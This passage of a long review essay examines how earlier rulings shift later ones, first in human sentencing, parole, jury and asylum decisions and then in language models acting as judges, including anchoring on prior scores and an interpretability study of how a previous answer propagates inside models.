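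The increase was larger for defendants who resembled the murderer. It was 186 days larger for those of the same race as the murderer than for those of another race. A little over half of the defendants probably shared the murderer's race, so the figures imply that the others saw almost no increase. The increase was also 211 days larger for defendants facing the more serious felony charges, but that result is borderline (p = 0.053) and may reflect the greater discretion judges have over serious felonies.

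The effect falls mainly on Black defendants, because 76% of the people convicted of first-degree murder in the county are Black. Their sentences rose by 131 days more than other defendants' did. Black defendants already receive sentences 142 days longer than others with the same recorded characteristics, so the gap almost doubles for those ten days. Srinivasan doesn't establish how much of the usual gap comes from prejudice and how much from unrecorded differences between the crimes. About 6% of defendants are sentenced within ten days of a murder sentence by the same judge.

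The main weakness in the evidence is that a judge who expects a long murder hearing might put off other difficult cases until afterwards. The share of serious felonies did indeed rise by about 2% in the ten days after a murder sentence. Srinivasan controls for the seriousness of the charge, but the cases could also have been worse in ways not recorded in the data. However, the prosecution, defence and judge usually agree on hearing dates weeks or months ahead, and the share of serious felonies rose by a similar amount in two earlier periods without any increase in sentences.

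The p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results, because Srinivasan's standard errors treat the sentences as independent even though the same judges' sentences appear in several comparisons.

Srinivasan calls the effect "anchoring-like" because a murder case involves much more than a large number. The case may also leave a judge angry, frightened, or convinced that violent crime is more common than they had thought. Srinivasan can't rule these explanations out, but doubts that an emotional reaction would last 40 days in judges who regularly deal with violence. Permanent learning is a poor explanation because the effect fades. The method works only for rare crimes, since judges sentence ordinary felonies too often to leave a clean period for comparison, so it can't be used to test whether one burglary sentence influences the next.

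### Judges who sentenced two offenders

An experiment avoids the problem of timing because the researchers choose the order of the cases at random. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, asked judges to imagine that two unrelated offenders were due for sentencing that morning. One had committed manslaughter and the other a lesser offence, such as forcing his way into a coworker's home and threatening to beat him over a debt. Half of the judges sentenced the lesser offender first, and the rest began with the manslaughter.

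The table gives the average sentences in years. The Dutch figures include suspended sentences.

| Judges | Lesser offence, sentenced first | Lesser offence, after manslaughter | Manslaughter, sentenced first | Manslaughter, after lesser offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 new US military judges | 1.15 | 1.61 | 8.52 | 6.65 |
| 39 Arizona judges | 0.56 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| 62 Dutch judges | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 | 5.79 |

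In all three groups, judges who had just sentenced the manslaughter offender gave the lesser offender three to seven months more than judges who sentenced the lesser offender first, a statistically significant difference in each group. Starting with the lesser offender reliably shortened the manslaughter sentence only among the military judges, by almost two years. Rachlinski and colleagues found no sign of a contrast effect. They suggest that judges felt freer to raise a short sentence than to lower a long one.

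This is the most direct evidence that one sentence can pull the next toward it. The groups were small and the offenders invented, so the exact effect sizes mean little. But the judges were real, and most of the Arizona and Dutch ones had years of experience. The same result appeared under three legal systems and agrees with the Cook County finding. Older laboratory evidence is less consistent. Srinivasan cites a 1976 experiment by Pepitone and DiNubile, the closest to the Cook County situation, that found the opposite effect.

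### When a number is useful information

Most anchoring experiments with judges involve only one case. Researchers give every judge the same file, add a number for a randomly chosen group, and compare the results. In another experiment by Rachlinski and colleagues, Canadian judges set compensation for the pain and suffering of a man injured by a careless delivery driver. Half also read a reminder of the national limit on such awards, which was then between about $330,000 and $370,000. The median award was $85,000 with the reminder and $57,500 without it. Among newly elected New York judges, mentioning a limit of $750,000 raised the median from $100,000 to $250,000.

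A legal maximum is not evidence of how badly a particular man's neck hurts. The proposed explanation is that a large number changes the judge's sense of scale, so an award of $50,000 begins to look small. The same could happen with prison sentences, since six months looks short after nine years.

But the number may also carry information, depending on who mentions it. The Canadian experiment ran in three versions, in different years:

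| Who mentioned the limit | Median award without the reminder | Median award with it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| The plaintiff | $87,500 | $97,500 |
| Nobody in particular | $55,000 | $60,000 |

A company that reminds the court of the maximum award may seem to fear a very large one, which gives the judge a weak clue that the injury is worse than it looks. Rachlinski and colleagues accept that the judges may have reasoned this way, but argue that they had enough facts to ignore the reminder. The difference between versions could also be partly due to chance. Judges who saw no reminder read almost the same case in each version, yet their median awards ranged from $45,000 to $87,500.

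The same question arises when judges follow a prosecutor's request for a particular sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that this may be rational, because a prosecutor knows the file and the usual penalties, so the request is some evidence of what the crime deserves. That defence is much weaker for other experiments they review, in which the suggested sentence came from a journalist's phone call or a heckler in the courtroom. Many of these experiments also told participants to consider whether the suggested sentence was too high or too low before choosing their own. Real courts don't require this step, and the effect can disappear without it.

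Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students a manslaughter case with sentencing requests from both sides. The prosecution asked for 105 or 153 months and the defence for 75 or 27, with either side going first. Both requests influenced the students' sentences, but their order made no difference. Anchoring within a case therefore doesn't always favour the first number.

A judge has less reason to rely on a sentence they have just given to an unrelated offender than on a prosecutor's request, because the earlier sentence contains no evidence about the next crime and is based only on what the judge already knew. The experiment with two offenders is therefore better evidence of bias than most anchoring studies.

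### Pairs of similar cases

If a wish to be consistent explains the Old Bailey verdicts, people who decide two similar cases should move the second decision toward the first. Troop and Lagnado (2025) tested this prediction with invented life-or-death cases in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*. They ran five experiments with 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople, and the first three tested the effect of an earlier case.

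In the first experiment, a hospital patient wanted to die because of his condition and donate his organs, which could save two other people. He had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. The court had to decide whether he could end his life on hospital premises, so that the organs would be in good condition. The next two experiments involved a shipwreck after which starving sailors killed and ate a crewmate, then argued that they had acted to save their own lives. In one case, the crew drew lots and the captain lost. In the other, the captain and the mate secretly agreed to kill the apprentice and did so while he slept.

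The table shows how often participants granted the request or convicted the sailors. The third experiment's figures come from the preprint of *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*.

| Decision | Case decided first or alone | Case decided after the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the request (multiple sclerosis) | 62% | 39% |
| Grant the request (depression) | 21% | 9% |
| Convict (captain, after drawing lots) | 37% | 48% |
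| Convict (apprentice, killed in secret) | 71% | 82% |
| Convict (apprentice, third experiment) | 71% | 92% |

The first row shows what consistency would predict. Most people refused the depressed patient's request, and those who had considered his case first were also much less willing to grant the request of the patient with multiple sclerosis. The apprentice results go the other way. Most people acquitted the sailors who had drawn lots, but considering that case first made participants more likely to convict the sailors who killed the apprentice. The 11-point rise in convictions in the second experiment was of borderline significance (p = 0.07), though participants also rated the sailors' defence as clearly less reasonable. The larger rise in the third experiment is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in the captain's case was not statistically significant.

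In every row, people judged a case more harshly when they decided it second. This would happen if people generally became stricter after one difficult case, however they had ruled on it. The experiments also varied which case people saw first, whereas the Old Bailey study measured the effect of the previous verdict. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a ruling moves the next one in either the same or the opposite direction, but they do show that order can change the majority decision, as it did for the patient with multiple sclerosis.

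Troop and Lagnado considered another explanation, that the first case draws attention to something people would otherwise miss. The captain's case, for example, shows that the sailors could have drawn lots instead of picking the weakest. To test this, they had a prosecutor make the point directly, without an earlier case. The conviction rate was 75% with the argument and 71% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fifth experiment, the prosecutor told the story of a real whaling crew that had drawn lots. Many more participants mentioned a fairer way to choose the victim (37%, compared with 9% without the story), but convictions barely changed (68%, compared with 63%).

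The fourth experiment tested whether discussion would bring out the same point. Student groups of four to six debated the apprentice's case, and then each member gave a private verdict. Members convicted 72% of the time, the same rate as students who had decided alone. Nearly all group members kept to their group's verdict, including 57 of the 64 whose group had convicted. They may have wanted to be consistent, or the discussion may have persuaded them. The groups decided only one case, so the experiment can't show whether they would have carried their verdict over to the next defendant, as the Old Bailey juries seem to have done.

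## The dispute over parole boards and the order of their cases

Israeli parole boards are the best-known example of judges whose rulings seem to depend on the order of their cases. But most of the evidence concerns how many cases a board had heard since its last break, not how it ruled in the previous case. If judges simply grow stricter through the morning, a prisoner's chances depend on their place in the queue, regardless of whether the previous prisoner was granted parole.

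The two effects are easy to confuse in a record of rulings. Suppose the chance of parole falls evenly from 65% to zero over a session of twelve cases, and no ruling influences another. Parole would still be about 15 percentage points more likely after a grant than after a refusal, because most grants come early, when the next prisoner's chances are also good. A study of consecutive parole rulings therefore has to control for each case's place in the session.

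### Rulings between meal breaks

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. The judges sat on two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Each board had a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. A judge decided about 23 cases a day, at an average of six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a late-morning snack and lunch. About a fifth of the requests were for something other than parole, such as a move to another prison.

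Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After each break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions wear judges out mentally, and that tired judges prefer to leave things as they are. Refusing does seem to be less work. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and grants took 7.4, and the written decisions for grants were nearly twice as long. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, cited it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as evidence about tired and hungry judges. Advocates of AI in courts have since cited it too.

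The drop in approvals from 65% to zero overstates what most prisoners faced. The graph covers 95% of the cases in each session, and its last points come from the few sessions that ran long. If it covered only 80%, the drop would be about 45 percentage points. Almost half of the rulings counted as refusals were postponements, and the board looked at those cases again about a month later on average.

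Even so, the effect is suspiciously large for mental fatigue. Glöckner (2016) calculates in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to almost two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on mental depletion, with 2,142 participants in total, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A gap this wide is a good reason to look for other causes, although a morning of real hearings may well be more tiring than a short laboratory task.

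### Who went last

The fatigue explanation depends on late cases being as strong as early ones. Danziger and colleagues say that the order of cases depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that the lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't follow the hearings. Prisoners at the beginning and end of a session had similar criminal records and had served similar lengths of time.

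Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and heard a different account. According to Glöckner's summary, boards might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last within a session. These prisoners win parole less often, so the success rate would fall during a session even if the judge's standards never changed. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they didn't report how much of it remained.

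Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied 804 parole requests decided in 2005, 2006 and 2008 by the same boards as in the 2011 study. Two of the three researchers behind the 2011 study also worked on this one, so it isn't a fully independent check. The chance of parole fell from 60% to around 30% within a session, about half the drop in the 2011 study. After controls for the prisoner's record, the judge and other factors, each further place in the queue lowered the chance by 1.4 percentage points.

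The critics were right that prisoners with lawyers tended to go earlier. Prisoners in the first three places of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later ones, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole than similar prisoners without one. Multiplied together, these differences would account for only about three points of the 30-point fall. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late one did, representation would account for only 18 points. Meier and colleagues also analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and concluded that representation doesn't explain the decline.

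It is still unclear how the boards set the order. According to the 2011 study, it followed the lawyers' arrival, but only about 40% of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer. *Early Release and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and Meier, 2020), an earlier version of the newer study, says that the order followed the arrival of vans from the prisons, with some allowance for lawyers. Officials cited in the 2025 version say that the prison service set the order at random. Apart from legal representation, Meier and colleagues checked eleven characteristics and found no clear relation to a prisoner's place in the queue. This makes a hidden difference between early and late cases less likely but doesn't rule it out.

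### Glöckner's simulation

Glöckner tested whether scheduling could produce a decline even if the cases came in random order and the judge decided each one purely on merit. Grants take longer than refusals, and a judge who is about to have lunch may not want to start a case that looks long. The simulation works as follows:

1. Create 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a grant, the same share as in the real data.
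2. Give each case a length, with the real averages of 7.4 minutes for grants and 5.2 for refusals, plus random variation.
3. Let the judge hear cases until the next one would take the session past 60 minutes.
4. End the session there and make that long case the first one after the break.
5. Calculate the share of grants at each place in the session.

The judge needs only a rough idea of how long a case will take, which the amount of paperwork might provide, and doesn't need to know how the case will end. With five minutes left in the session, 12% of the cases that deserve a grant are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the others. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 cases.

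| With five minutes left | All cases | Short enough to start | Left until after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve a grant | 360 | 43 | 317 |
| Deserve a refusal | 640 | 294 | 346 |
| Share of grants | 36% | 13% | 48% |

An unbiased judge in this position would grant 13% of the requests heard just before the break and 48% of those postponed until after it. In the full simulation, the share of requests granted started at about 45% and fell toward zero.

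This requires a judge who can guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew no details of upcoming cases. Glöckner thinks staff might have given them hints. He also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops only after a case has run past the limit, and the decline disappeared. A decline of about 15 points returned when he made consecutive rulings slightly similar and then dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. Dropping these cases creates a decline because the case that runs past the limit is more often a long one, and therefore more often a grant.

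Glöckner estimates that scheduling could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, or roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the original 65-point drop. The upper estimate is probably too high, because the percentages in the table assume that hearing times have a standard deviation of two minutes, when it was actually about five. Glöckner reports similar curves from a version with a wider, more realistic spread. But with the settings he gives for that version, the share of grants among cases short enough to start is 28% instead of 13%, which suggests a shallower decline. Scheduling also can't easily explain why the first prisoners of the day did so well, since a board is unlikely to postpone a long case to another day.

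Meier and colleagues used their newer data to test the explanation that judges save long cases for after the break. If they did, hearings would be longer at the start of a session, but length had practically no relation to a case's place. The decline was smaller without the first three or the last three cases of each session, but still substantial. Meier and colleagues suggest that their decline is smaller than the original one partly because they kept the cases at the end of each session, which fits Glöckner's warning about removing them. Scheduling and the trimmed data therefore probably explain part of the original decline. Neither these nor lawyers seem to explain the more moderate decline that remains. Fatigue, hunger and mood are possible causes, but none of these studies measured them.

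### Whether one grant leads to another

The Israeli data also contain some evidence about how earlier rulings influence later ones. Danziger and colleagues checked whether judges had a daily quota of grants, which would make them less likely to grant a request after granting many others. They found instead that judges who had granted a larger share of requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one.

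*A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta, 2019) examined this more closely with the same 1,112 rulings. If granting a request is more tiring than refusing it, and tired judges refuse more often, each grant should make the next one less likely. But with the number of cases heard and the time spent in the session held constant, each earlier grant raised the odds of another by about 43%. For a prisoner with a 36% chance of a grant, changing one earlier refusal in the session to a grant would raise that chance to about 45%. This is strong evidence against the idea that grants in particular tire judges, but judges could still become stricter because they are generally tired or hungry.

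The pattern looks like positive dependence, as with the Old Bailey juries, but it could be partly or wholly an artefact. Pooling judges who become stricter at different speeds during a session creates spurious positive dependence, just as pooling lenient and harsh judges does. When Daljord and colleagues allowed for such differences between judges, the average effect fell by about half. The remaining effect would raise a 36% chance of parole to only 40%. The estimate was positive for five of the eight judges and negative for three, and only two of the positive estimates were clearly different from zero. The analysis also didn't control for legal representation, so a run of prisoners with lawyers could look like a judge repeating earlier grants.

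Daljord and colleagues counted all the grants so far in a session, not just the previous ruling. Meier and colleagues mention in a footnote that judges in their newer data were also more likely to grant parole after granting it to the previous prisoner. Unlike Chen and colleagues, who studied asylum judges, neither team set out to isolate the effect of the previous ruling. The parole evidence therefore gives only weak support for positive dependence, much weaker than the support for a decline within sessions.

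### Judges and juries that became more lenient

Other decision makers change in the opposite direction as they work through their cases. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* (Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analysed 386,109 American asylum decisions and 20,796 jury verdicts from eighteenth-century London. The judges and juries became more lenient as they decided more cases, and a break didn't return them to their earlier strictness. If fatigue were responsible, a break should have at least partly reversed the change.

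Plonsky and colleagues attribute the growing leniency to a wish to be, or at least appear, consistent. The first ruling in a series has no earlier one to contradict, but anyone who challenges the fifth can compare it with four others. If rejected applicants are more likely than the government to bring a challenge, a judge can reduce the risk of being shown to be inconsistent by favoring applicants, and has more reason to do so as the rulings accumulate. The earlier rulings are still on record after a break, which would explain why the leniency persists.

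Bindler and Hjalmarsson also attribute their Old Bailey results to a wish for consistency, but they mean that juries repeated their previous verdict, whether it was a conviction or an acquittal. A jury could show both patterns, convicting less often as the days go on but still being more likely to convict straight after a conviction than after an acquittal.

The leniency was stronger among more experienced decision makers, as Plonsky and colleagues expected, which counts against the idea that newcomers were still learning how strict to be. But the cause is less well established than the pattern. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 version of the study for the possibility that contrast effects were responsible. Fear of challenges also doesn't explain the Israeli boards' decisions well. It could make a board stricter if its likely critics opposed early release, but a lunch break should not remove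 that fear.

These results show that a long series of decisions doesn't generally make people harsher, so the parole result is a poor basis for predictions about other courts. They don't rule out that the Israeli judges were tired. Meier and colleagues note that the asylum judges decided at most five cases a day, far fewer than a parole board.

### Temperature and asylum rulings

A separate dispute shows how easily such a result can depend on which cases researchers include. Heyes and Saberian reported in 2019 that American immigration judges were about 1.1 percentage points less likely to grant asylum for every 10°F rise in the outdoor temperature, although they worked indoors. Roodman (2025) reviewed the dispute in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*.

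Spamann (2022) found several errors in the original analysis. For example, it counted withdrawn and abandoned applications as denials, and it matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, with weather from Arlington, Texas. Correcting the errors reduced the estimate by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. When Spamann extended the data from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, judges appeared slightly more likely to grant asylum on warmer days.

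Heyes and Saberian accepted many of the corrections but got a result close to their original one by leaving out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of their cases. They argued that special rules applied to many of these applicants, which Roodman takes to mean that judges had less discretion. Roodman found no sign of this, since judges' grant rates varied as widely for Chinese applicants as for others. Heyes and Saberian had also found that California's parole board granted fewer requests on warmer days in 2012–2015, but the effect almost disappeared when Roodman ran the same analysis on 2016–2019. He concludes that the original asylum finding came from publication bias or some other selection of results.

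The Israeli result has held up better, since it reappeared in newly collected cases at about half the size. But outsiders have been less able to check it. Glöckner couldn't get the original data because the people who had supplied it to Danziger and colleagues didn't allow sharing. Daljord and colleagues later obtained that data and reproduced the decline. A confidentiality agreement with the courts covers the newer rulings.

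## The view that AI models repeat human sequence effects

Language models don't have the fatigue and hunger that may explain some of the pattern in parole decisions, but their earlier rulings can still affect later ones if several cases share one context. In the experiment that controls best for the merits of each case, three models were less likely to rule a given way if they had just ruled that way, as the asylum judges were. Other experiments found shifts toward an earlier score or number, and some found shifts with no clear human counterpart.

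### Thirty proposals in 200 orders

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Tianxi Li and Jie Ding tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 30 research proposals. Each model went through the proposals in 200 random orders. For each order, it saw all the proposals in one context and accepted or rejected them one by one, making 6,000 decisions in total.

Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came immediately after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. Up to about 3.4 percentage points of this gap could occur without any sequence effect, because the proposals left after an acceptance are slightly weaker on average.

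Li and Ding therefore fitted a formula that takes the quality of each proposal into account. In its simplest version it reads:

log-odds of acceptance = q + β·(previous rating) + γ·(first in batch) + u

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so they are zero when the chance of acceptance p is 50% and positive when it is higher. The four terms are:

- q, the quality of the proposal in the model's eyes, estimated from its ratings in all 200 batches
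- β, the effect of the previous rating, which counts as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection
- γ, an adjustment for the first proposal in a batch, which has no predecessor
- u, a shift shared by the whole batch, because a model is stricter in some batches than in others

Because the formula includes q, β compares the same proposal after an acceptance and after a rejection, so it no longer matters which proposals are left. The batch term u prevents the spurious positive dependence that mixing lenient and strict batches would create.

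The effect of the previous rating was negative in all three models, including −0.53 for Gemini and −1.06 for Claude. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 37% chance after an acceptance with Gemini and a 26% chance with Claude. A strong proposal with a 95% chance after a rejection would drop only to 92% with Gemini and 87% with Claude. Clear cases like this probably help explain why Gemini's raw gap is much smaller than 13 points.

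Only the latest rating affected Gemini's next one, while the last three affected Claude's, with effects of −1.06, −0.38 and −0.31 from most recent to oldest. A model targeting a certain number of acceptances would weight all its earlier ratings equally. Claude's pattern looks more like that of the baseball umpires, who reacted most strongly to their latest call.

Claude was also far more likely to accept whichever proposal came first. Li and Ding used the fitted values to simulate a batch of six proposals, five of them equally good and one slightly better. The expected acceptance rate for a typical proposal was 91% in the first position, 42% in the second, and between 51% and 54% in later positions. The rate was lowest in the second position because a proposal there almost always followed an acceptance. Gemini's rates stayed between 66% and 70% in every position.

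Strictness also varied a good deal between batches. A proposal with a 50% chance in an average batch would have a 66% chance with Gemini, and a 75% chance with GPT-5.4-mini, in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. The batch a proposal was in could therefore matter as much as the previous rating.

To check the formula, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches and used the values estimated from the old data to predict how often each kind of rating would follow another. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell within the predicted 95% ranges, so the formula describes the ratings well, at least for these proposals.

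A negative β doesn't reveal the cause, because either a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy could produce it. The formula includes the previous rating but not the previous proposal's quality. Adding that quality would be a better test here than it was for asylum judges, because 200 ratings of the same proposal measure its quality much more accurately than a few facts in an asylum file measure the strength of a case.

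### Twelve models with a history of yes or no

The sorted batch described earlier, which ran from clear-yes to clear-no items, came from a 2026 study whose main experiment tested 12 models. The experiment used 63 items: 21 pieces of code, 21 online comments and 21 meals. Each model judged every item ten times with no earlier verdicts, and ten times after a conversation containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts on other items. Those verdicts were mostly yes, mostly no, or half of each. They were correct, but the author wrote them in advance, so the experiment measures how models react to verdicts they are given, not to decisions they made themselves.

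The data suggest that models move away from the answer that prevails in the conversation, by about five percentage points on average, although the author concludes that they move toward it. The bias score is the change in the probability of the prevailing answer, so the reported average of −0.054 means that this probability fell.

An example in the appendix confirms this scoring. One comment called a plan the dumbest idea ever. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the comment inappropriate ten times out of ten when shown the comment alone, but appropriate ten times out of ten after ten mostly negative verdicts on other comments. This complete switch from no to yes scored −1.

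With that definition, the averages for the two one-sided histories read as follows:

| Earlier verdicts | Average score | Change from judging the item alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −0.113 | "No" 11 points less likely |
| Mostly yes | +0.053 | "Yes" 5 points more likely |

Both histories therefore made the models more likely to say yes. A separate test on the pieces of code, using probabilities taken directly from two small models, supports this. GPT-4.1 Nano started with a 13% chance of approving a piece of code and Llama 3.2 3B with 14%, and every one-sided history raised that chance in both. The conclusion that models drift toward "no" can't be right for these two, because their scores on the same code with an even mix of earlier verdicts were −0.30 and −0.45, and a probability of 13% or 14% can't fall that far.

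So the models followed the majority after a run of yeses but moved against it after a run of noes. The rise in yeses was also about six points larger after mostly negative verdicts than after mostly positive ones, which is negative dependence, as in Li and Ding's experiment. This comparison is less certain than theirs because it rests on two averages that may not cover exactly the same mix of items. Yeses may have risen in both cases because the models are too strict when they judge an item alone, and correct examples of any kind give them a more reasonable standard.

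Other findings don't depend on the direction of the shift. The average score was further from zero on close calls, where a model's answers varied most between repeated runs (−0.135), than where the model always gave the same answer (−0.041). In 15% of all combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave to the item alone, though some close calls would have changed by chance.

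Larger models usually shifted less. The average shift was 12 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 4 for GPT-5.2, and 8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It shifted slightly more than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the study has much less data on these two models.

Five earlier verdicts shifted the models' answers about as much as fifty did, although the probabilities for Llama 3.2 3B moved further with fifty. The experiment didn't test fewer than five. In another test on GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama, five negative verdicts among 45 mixed ones had the same effect whether they came at the start of the conversation, at the end or spread throughout. This differs from the human results, in which the latest case usually mattered most.

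Any earlier conversation might have this effect, so the author also replaced the verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. The score moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore came from seeing earlier judgments.

The average effect depends on how unclear answers are counted. About 7% of the responses contained no clear yes or no, often because the model replied that it depends. The measured effect is 0.17 standard deviations, but it would be 0.025 if all the unclear responses had gone in the direction that weakens it most, and 0.32 if they had all gone the other way. Neither extreme is likely, but the size of the average effect is less certain than one might expect from 84,000 responses.

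### One answer traced inside the model

To find out how an earlier answer reaches a later one, Marcus Armstrong looked inside 22 models whose weights anyone can download. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, a model answers two yes/no questions about the same subject, for example whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "yes" and once as "no", and left everything else unchanged. The effect is the difference in the log-odds of a yes to the second question:

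effect = log-odds(yes | first answer yes) − log-odds(yes | first answer no)

Across 3,600 pairs of questions, changing the answer to the first question changed the probability of a yes to the second. The average change was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and 71 points in the other, a very small model.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which its successive layers update. Armstrong located the part of these numbers that carries the first answer in three steps:

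1. Record the numbers at the first answer when it is "yes", and again when it is "no".
2. Subtract one list from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, along which "yes" and "no" lie apart.
3. Repeat this for many questions and average the results to get one shared direction, g.

When two questions had similar directions, the answer to one tended to shift the answer to the other the same way. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, and similar wording didn't explain it.

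A correlation doesn't show that the direction causes the effect, so Armstrong removed it. If h is the model's list of numbers at some point in the text, and m is the usual amount of g in ordinary text, the edited list is:

h − (h·g − m)·g

Here h·g is the amount of g in h. If that amount is 5 and the usual amount is 1, the edit subtracts four units of g and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The edit covered the whole conversation, in the layers where information from the first answer reaches later words. At most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% of the effect in the instruction-tuned models, which are raw text predictors further trained to be assistants. These results are strong evidence that the direction g carries the influence of the first answer.

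The same direction can push later answers either way. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Chinese model, the second answer moved toward the first in 12% of pairs when the instructions asked the model to answer as a member of the public in a survey, and in 81% when they described it as a helpful assistant. In all three comparisons Armstrong could make between a raw model and its instruction-tuned version, pushing toward "yes" along g produced a "no" on more questions in the tuned version.

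Some of these reactions are reasonable, since someone who has said that chess is a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. A second asylum claim has no such connection to the first, and Armstrong didn't test whether the same direction carries a verdict from one case to an unrelated one. But the content of the questions can't explain the reversal in the Qwen model, because the questions stayed the same.

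Removing the direction has side effects. It made Gemma-2-27B far worse at predicting ordinary text until Armstrong left the first token of the conversation untouched. Even then, two small Qwen models changed their answers to 34% and 40% of questions asked in isolation. The direction therefore also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

### Scores from an earlier review

A model may also see an earlier verdict as a numerical score. Many companies have one model write a text and another score it, and send the text back for revision if the score is too low. If the next reviewer sees the old score, that score may act as an anchor. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight models and 20 texts of moderate to good quality, such as summaries and short stories.

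The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. The other also described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which a program had picked at random from the numbers below 4. The text was identical in both versions.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
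| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in the average score was statistically reliable for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for the other kinds of text.

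If this were ordinary anchoring, a previous score of 1 should lower the new score more than a previous score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on two texts. The model gave a piece of creative writing 5.0 without any history, 4.8 when told only that it was a revision, and about 4.4 when also shown a previous score, almost regardless of what that score was. On a summary, however, each extra point in the previous score raised the new one by about 0.27. The model seems to have reacted to the earlier failure in both cases, but to the number itself only for the summary.

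Nobody told the models that the scores were random, so a model might reasonably treat a failing score as a hint that something is wrong with the text, just as a judge might learn something from a prosecutor's request. But the old score supposedly described an earlier draft, and the models could read the new draft themselves. The experiment also used only failing scores, so it doesn't show whether a high score would lead models to overrate a poor text.

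A second test used real marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories, from compliant to prohibited. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an older program had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11% when it did. Kapetanovic and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label for each of 219 messages that the older program had labelled correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

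Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict prevented that loss of accuracy. But in a separate test on a summary, this instruction didn't reduce the fall in the score, and telling the model to reason step by step made the fall larger.

In these tests, the earlier verdict concerns the same text or message that the model is judging, so they are closer to the experiments in which judges read about a legal maximum than to a series of separate cases. They show that an earlier verdict can pull a model's judgment toward it, but not that a low score for one applicant would lower the next applicant's score.

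### Orders that follow the last demand

The newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in management research, is a better test of how models react to a series of unrelated outcomes. A shopkeeper must order stock before knowing how much customers will want, and unsold units are worthless. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this task to three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, for 15 rounds at a time. In the basic version, each unit sold for 12 francs and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

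The best order is the quantity that demand will stay at or below with probability (price − cost)/price. At a cost of 3 francs, this probability is 75% and the best order is 225 units every round. At a cost of 9 francs, it is 25% and the best order is 75 units. The models learned the actual demand after each round, but it had no bearing on the next round, so they had no reason to change their order.

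They changed it almost every time, usually toward the last demand. The table shows what happened after the largest 25% of forecasting errors. The ranges cover runs that began with either the cheap or the expensive product. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon.

| | Toward the last demand | Away from it | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86–93% | 7% | 0–7% |
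| GPT-4o | 83–100% | 0–8% | 0–8% |
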